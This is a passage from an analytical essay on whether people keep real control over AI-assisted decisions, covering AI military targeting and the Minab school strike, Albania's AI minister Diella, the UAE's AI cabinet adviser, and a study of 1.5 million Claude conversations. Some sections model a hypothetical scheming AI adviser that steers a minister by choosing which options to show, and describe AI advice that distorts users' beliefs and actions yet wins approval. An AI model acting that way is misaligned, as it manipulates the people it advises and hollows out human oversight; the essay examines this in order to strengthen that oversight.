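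A reviewer with 72 seconds could read what a target is supposed to be and when somebody last verified it. A reviewer with 14 minutes could also look the place up on a public map and compare old and recent satellite pictures of it. She still would not have time to question the source of the intelligence or find out who lives next door, which might take hours.

These figures are illustrative. CENTCOM may have had hundreds of reviewers, and they could have studied many of the first day's targets for months beforehand. If several people had to approve each target, each of them would have had less time. But the last row shows that the shortage of time is partly a choice. An army that can do the work of 2,000 people with 20 could keep another 180 to check targets. It would still use 90% fewer people, and a reviewer could spend more than two hours on each target.

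### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. A UN mission counted 157 and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

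Within two weeks, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault and suggested that outdated information about the site was the cause. American forces believed they were attacking a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and that the cause was probably a common kind of human error. Semafor's sources agreed. Public information showed a school on the site, and satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with old information had little reason to look.

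Three sources later told CNN that the Pentagon's own targeting platform had repeatedly warned staff to verify old intelligence again, and that officials had ignored the warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If so, the software correctly flagged the problem and people overruled it. Their mistake would have been the opposite of the one made by Skitka and her colleagues' students, who trusted a computer that had missed something.

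The role of AI in the strike remains unknown. The investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April, according to a CNN report that KEYT carried, but an official said the military then needed to examine the failures further. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published the findings. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but the officer who made it may have had only the same outdated information.

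American forces made mistakes like this before they had Maven. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) lists a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. So a slower process run by people isn't necessarily careful. There is also little sign that AI has made the process more careful. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. It reports that harm increased after the software arrived, though this doesn't prove that the software caused the increase.

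### Which decisions cannot wait

Commanders defend speed as necessary for survival. Cooper said AI lets American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". In a book he published under his initials, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit called people a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. This is the same argument as the one about competing firms, but with higher stakes. If two equal forces are hunting each other's missile launchers, and one takes ten minutes to approve a shot while the other takes one minute, the slower force may soon have no launchers left. Each side therefore has a reason to drop its checks, even if both would prefer to keep them.

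Whether a check is worth making depends on what escapes while somebody makes it. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the targets a machine proposes are wrong and that a check catches a fraction *c* of those. Hitting a wrong target does harm *H*, hitting a right one is worth *V*, and a fraction *r* of the right targets get away during the check. If the check never rejects a right target, it is worth making when

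*pcH* > (1 − *p*)*rV*

Suppose a mobile launcher stays in one place for half an hour on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. A five-minute check would let about 15% of such launchers escape. If 10% of the proposed targets are wrong and the check catches half of them, the check is worth making if hitting a wrong target is at least 2.8 times as bad as losing a right one. An officer might reasonably skip it if the launcher is about to fire at a city. A building doesn't leave, so *r* is zero, and the check is worth making whenever the harm it could prevent is large enough to justify the reviewer's time.

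Most American targets in Iran were planned in advance. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 were "dynamic" targets that emerged in real time, LatestLY reported, which leaves almost 70% that were planned. CSET says the American military normally plans its daily air missions over 72 hours, so officers could spend half an hour checking a target without delaying the mission, while other staff arranged the aircraft, fuel and weapons.

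The first day was also the busiest, and the United States had chosen the date. Hitting many sites at once made military sense, because air defences that survive the first hour can shoot down aircraft that arrive in the second. But the need for speed that day doesn't explain why officials could not have verified old intelligence in the weeks before.

An even clearer example comes from Gaza, where +972 Magazine's sources said another system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on Lavender's list and alerted an officer when they came home, often at night. The officer needed to know quickly that a man was home, but somebody could have checked whether he was a militant during the days when the software was tracking him. B. attributed the hurry to superiors who told him, "Bring us more targets." By the officers' own account, each strike also had little value. One of them called the junior militants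 "garbage targets", and the army saved its expensive bombs for other people.

AI can speed up some military work without reducing human judgement. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites a general who said AI had cut the time needed to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who is warned sooner has more time to decide what to do.

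Neither war fully tests the competitive argument, because neither Hamas nor Iran was choosing targets at anything like this pace. Ukraine is a better test because its enemy matches it in drones. But one Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged, and the companies the newspaper interviewed thought the risk to civilians was too high. That may change as the software improves, but for now Ukraine's experience suggests that a force under extreme pressure can still find it worth waiting for a person to decide.

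The United States chose targets much faster than Iran but did not get the victory it expected. Cooper says American forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days. By July he was telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, according to Axios. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war shows that choosing targets faster than the enemy is not enough to win, though one war can't show that speed is useless, and nobody knows how a slower campaign would have gone.

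The case for leaving people out is strongest in defence against incoming missiles, where there may be only seconds to respond. People are also unreliable in such moments. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. In missile defence, officers have to decide beforehand what the system may fire at and where it may be switched on.

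### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new weapons that would choose and attack targets by themselves. The directive exempts from this review some human-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, and OpenAI's agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI still cited that version at the end of February 2026. The department can change the directive without a vote in Congress.

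The rule doesn't require a human in the loop, and it sets no minimum for review time, evidence or the number of reviewers. It also mainly covers weapons. If Maven recommends a building as a target and a pilot bombs it on an officer's orders, a person has chosen to use force, however little the officer knew. Task & Purpose reports that military leaders keep promising that people will still make the final decisions, but that the extent of AI's involvement remains "fluid". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an "AI-first" strategy, which gives officers a reason to decide that a low level of judgement is appropriate.

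A more useful rule would require something that leaves a record. For example, an army could refuse to strike any fixed target unless somebody had verified the intelligence within the past month, and legislators could later check whether it had complied. If CNN's sources are right, such a rule would have stopped the strike on the school. The Decoder mentions another inexpensive safeguard, which is to compare targets automatically with public maps and send any conflict to a person. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features like this, "so they don't get them". He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

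Rival powers could also agree to keep people involved, which would reduce the pressure to drop checks. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. In China's account, according to Catherine Thorbecke, AI should stay "always under human control", which is broader and vaguer. Two years earlier, the White House had put in writing a narrower understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

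Even a written version of Bessent's agreement would be hard to enforce, because neither country will let the other watch its officers choose targets. The wording would also rule out little, because an officer who listens to a man's voice for 20 seconds before approving a strike would count as involved in the decision.

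## AI ministers and AI advisers in government

Ministers usually have days or weeks to make a decision, so a government can't use a lack of time to justify leaving one to AI. Albania has made an AI system a minister, at least in name, and the United Arab Emirates has announced an advisory seat in its cabinet for an AI system. Elsewhere, officials have started informally asking chatbots for advice.

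### Albania's minister for public contracts

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet member that would oversee all public contracts. He argued that bidding for them would be "100 percent free from corruption" because nobody could bribe or threaten it (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). A week later, its avatar told parliament that it upheld values like accountability as strictly as its human colleagues did. Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes, Fortune (2025) reported. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 of 140 votes.

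Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* describes the appointment as symbolic because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18. The president's decrees avoided this requirement by making Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for a "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to annul those parts of the decrees, and in October 2026 the court refused.

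Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) sets out the three grounds the court considered for hearing the case. The court can review general rules, but these decrees affected only the prime minister and created no new powers. It can settle disputes between branches of government, but the members who sued were not a party to one. It can also decide whether someone is eligible for office, but it found no office-holder whose eligibility it could examine. The court gave its full reasoning on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it called Diella a program for processing data in public purchasing, with no legal personality and no ministry behind it. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

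The court let the appointment stand because it had almost no legal effect. It added that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, so an official must still answer for each contract. The ruling protects the official's nominal authority, but an official who signed whatever a program recommended would still comply with it.

At present Diella doesn't seem to recommend much, and nothing made public shows that it has ever awarded or refused a contract. *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (DW, 2025) reported that in October 2025 it was still greeting visitors to e-Albania and giving simple answers. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, later told DW that there was no public evidence that it made decisions autonomously. By August 2026 Rama was promising that it would "eventually" help to evaluate bids. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has set a target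 of bringing AI into public purchasing by the autumn of next year, apparently 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. In November 2026 Diella acted as a spokesperson, introducing a new system of centralised purchasing in a video message, as 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* reported.

Staff at AKSHI, the state's information technology agency, build and run Diella. AKSHI used technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). The agency reports directly to Rama, as Nicole Anliker reported in the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors had AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy placed under house arrest. They suspect the two of belonging to a criminal group that rigged public tenders,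 steered contracts to connected companies and threatened competitors. Prosecutors also allege kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The supreme court later replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report twice a month. She was still under investigation on 3 November 2026, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

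These allegations concern people who awarded contracts, not the software, but they undermine the promise that came with it. According to a New York Times report relayed by Alfapress, someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption, or give it false data. A company that wanted to cheat would only need to influence the few people who write Diella's instructions, rather than bribe many purchasing officers. However, one program is easier to audit than hundreds of officers, provided the auditors don't work for AKSHI or the prime minister.

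In Albania, the AI has the ministerial title and people keep control, which is the reverse of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The arrangement could still reduce accountability, because a prime minister criticised over a contract could say that an impartial machine had chosen the winner.

A less famous Albanian project may matter more. According to Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026), as Albania prepares to join the European Union, its government has used AI since 2023 to speed up translating laws and merging each one with all its later amendments into one current text. The software has no official title, but if it mistranslates a clause and nobody notices, officials may apply the mistake for years.

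### The Emirates' cabinet adviser

The United Arab Emirates has more ambitious plans for AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a new Regulatory Intelligence Office, which was to link federal and local laws with court rulings and data on public services so that AI could track each law's effects and suggest amendments. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said this would make lawmaking faster and more precise, and the government hoped to cut the time needed by up to 70%. Rony Medaglia of Copenhagen Business School told the Financial Times that the country seemed to want AI as a kind of co-legislator.

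Two months later Sheikh Mohammed announced that a "National AI System" would join the cabinet and the boards of federal bodies and state companies as an advisory member from January 2026. It would analyse proposals and give technical advice but not vote. The Emirates also plan to run public services through AI agents. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, aims to automate all its government processes by 2027, and has introduced an assistant that can renew licences and pay bills for residents.

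The cabinet approved the office and Abu Dhabi introduced its assistant, but the 70% is a target. The adviser's appointment and starting date don't show that ministers listen to it. Outsiders can't compare its advice with what ministers decide, because the cabinet meets in private.

Even if the plans succeed, the rulers may not lose any control. Hereditary rulers govern the seven emirates, and the national assembly can advise on bills but cannot block them. Cabinets have relied on lawyers in the ministries to tell them what the law says and what a change would disrupt. If a cabinet can get those answers from its own software within minutes, it needs the lawyers less, and they have fewer chances to delay a bad idea. An AI that did exactly what the cabinet wanted could therefore shift power to the people at the top from everyone below them. Davidson expects this kind of concentration of power,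 rather than a loss of power by everyone.

### Officials who ask a chatbot

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done, or whether his government should do the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT". Kristersson's spokesman said that the prime minister did not share sensitive information with the chatbots.

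The use Kristersson described is fairly harmless, because a second opinion can add to a minister's choices as long as he has already formed his own. In 2025, New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The first question matters more, because a minister's explanation of a problem largely determines which solutions he considers.

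Members of parliament seem to use AI for speeches too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) mentions signs of this in Britain's House of Commons, where members suddenly began to say "I rise to speak" much more often in 2025. The phrase is common in American politics and in speeches written by chatbots. This is weak evidence that members are losing control to AI, since a phrase can spread by imitation and a member may use AI to polish an argument she has already chosen.

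Stronger evidence comes from the US Department of Transportation, which writes safety rules for aircraft, pipelines and trains. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The process often takes months or years, and the department wanted to cut it to about 30 days, with Gemini producing a draft in under 20 minutes. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that rules did not have to be perfect or even very good, only "good enough".

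American law provides some protection against a careless draft. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones, and a court can strike down a rule that the agency can't justify. But officials could use AI to summarise the comments and write the responses as well.

### How an adviser comes to decide

A month after the Swedish interview, Rama had an AI minister, Diella, that could not legally decide anything. In October 2025 he announced 83 AI assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament, joking that Diella was "pregnant" with them. They would tell absent members what they had missed and suggest whom to attack, which is closer to Kristersson's habit of consulting AI. Such assistants could have a good deal of influence even though they cannot vote.

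Part of that influence comes from choosing the options. Suppose there are ten ways to deal with a housing shortage, and an adviser shows the minister three. The minister picks the one he likes best. If the adviser knows his tastes, it can get its own favourite by showing it next to two options he likes even less. This fails only if the adviser's favourite is one of the two that he likes least. If their tastes are unrelated, the adviser therefore gets its way 80% of the time. An adviser that shows *k* of *n* options succeeds with probability

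(*n* − *k* + 1)/*n*

The AI adviser would still get its way 60% of the time if it showed the minister five of the ten options. If it had to show all ten, it would get its way 10% of the time, which is how often the two would agree by chance. Anyone reading the records of their meetings would see the minister choosing freely every time.

The example assumes a scheming adviser. An AI that merely leaned towards certain policies would have less influence, because it would not deliberately choose alternatives that look bad. Civil servants, lobbyists and the opposition can also point out what the adviser leaves out. Human advisers have always been able to slant a minister's options, but a minister can hire several who disagree. If those advisers all consult the same AI, they may all give the minister the same view.

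The person who writes the text also gains power by choosing its details. A minister might decide that airlines must compensate passengers for long delays. Somebody then has to define "long", set a deadline for payment and say who must prove the cause of the delay. These details can matter more to passengers than the principle does. The minister can change any of them, but only if she notices that there was a choice. Officials who start from a finished draft may adopt its choices and feel that they are their own. Most of the analysts did this in the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, although nobody has yet repeated that trial with officials.

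An adviser has an advantage when it is the only one to have read everything, because nobody else can tell what it left out. The eunuchs of the Tang court had this advantage. The British government has built a tool called Consult that sorts public consultation responses into themes. When the Scottish government first used it, on more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures, officials also sorted the responses themselves and got very similar results.

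This is a good precedent, and later checks could take much less work. Suppose 50,000 people respond to a consultation, and the AI's summary leaves out an objection that 1% of them made. An official who read 200 responses at random, which might take two days, would have an 87% chance of seeing the objection (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Sampling works less well for a long bill, because a single clause may change what all the others do.

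Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes a possible outcome in which representatives still hold votes and approve budgets, but the AI systems that write the recommendations have the power. Sahoo's simulation shows that this scenario is consistent, but it is not evidence that governments are moving in that direction.

### A million and a half conversations

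The largest study of how people hand decisions to AI looked at ordinary users. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They asked whether a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

AI models analysed the conversations, and no researcher read them. One model removed those in which the issue hardly arose, such as requests for technical help, and a stronger one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of harm. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of people's ratings.

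Severe potential to distort a user's actions appeared in roughly 250 of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1 in 6,000. Typically, people repeatedly asked what to say to a partner or relative and sent Claude's words unchanged. Some regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Severe potential to distort beliefs was more common, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for actions alone would mean almost 17,000 such conversations daily.

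The figure of 1 in 6,000 is less precise than it looks. Moderate cases of the same kind were about 53 times as common, at 1 in 113. If the AI had wrongly rated just 2% of those as severe, these errors alone would produce a rate of about 1 in 5,600. Checking that the AI's ratings fall within one level of a person's would not rule this out.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words or moral judgements in ways that did not reflect their own values. But users who had acted on false beliefs stayed satisfied, according to Anthropic's summary. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only reflect a change in who sent in ratings.

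The ratings are the most worrying result for governments. A minister who passes a bad law may not find out for years that it was bad, while someone who sends a bad message to an ex-partner may find out within the hour. If companies train AI advisers on users' immediate approval, they will reward advice that pleases a minister in the meeting.

Otherwise the study is weak evidence about officials. It covered only the consumer version of Claude and could not track people from one conversation to the next. In Anthropic's chart, about 3% of conversations on legal and government topics had moderate or severe potential, compared with more than 9% of conversations about relationships. But the legal and government category would include both a tenant arguing with a landlord and a minister planning a housing law.

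The definitions don't fit officials well either. A case counted as severe only if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. A minister who let AI decide one important law but otherwise made her own decisions would probably be a moderate case at most. She would not count as disempowered at all if the law suited her own values, even if voters had wanted something else. And if the same AI nudged a thousand officials in one direction, each conversation could look fine on its own.

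### Promises that people will stay in control

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported that Burnham had indicated these principles should come before a British law on AI, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. The compact's requirements will depend on wording that countries have yet to agree.

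A government whose ministers approved everything an AI wrote could probably sign such an agreement honestly. The table shows how it might comply with each part and what evidence would reveal the problem.

| Part of the compact | How a government with only nominal control could comply | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | A minister signs every decision | Give similar teams AI advisers with opposite leanings and compare their decisions |
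| Disclosure of risks and incidents | It reports failures and attacks, but not everyday reliance | Publish the AI's first draft of each law beside the final text |
| Independent checks | Inspectors test the AI but not the officials who use it | Plant errors in briefings and count how many officials catch |
| Beneficial use | It points to faster services | Nothing, since good results are possible with or without human control |

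Independent checks are the most promising part, if inspectors are allowed to test officials as well as software. Publishing first drafts would be cheaper, because journalists and opposition parties would do much of the checking for free. Ministers would dislike this, partly with good reason, since people give franker advice in private. Publishing the drafts only after a bill has become law would address some of that concern.

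Other recent pledges are no stricter. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported. Independent overseers could look for the evidence in the table only if governments gave them access to ministers' offices, which few have ever given anyone. The military promises that followed the talks between Trump and Xi have the same weakness.

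An agreement could also require governments to show that their officials can still do the work they give to AI. Each year, a department could draft one ordinary bill without AI, and outside lawyers could compare it with the bills drafted with AI. Drafting that bill would take some weeks longer. If the department could not produce a usable bill, its minister would know that she could reject the AI's drafts but no longer had staff who could write better ones.
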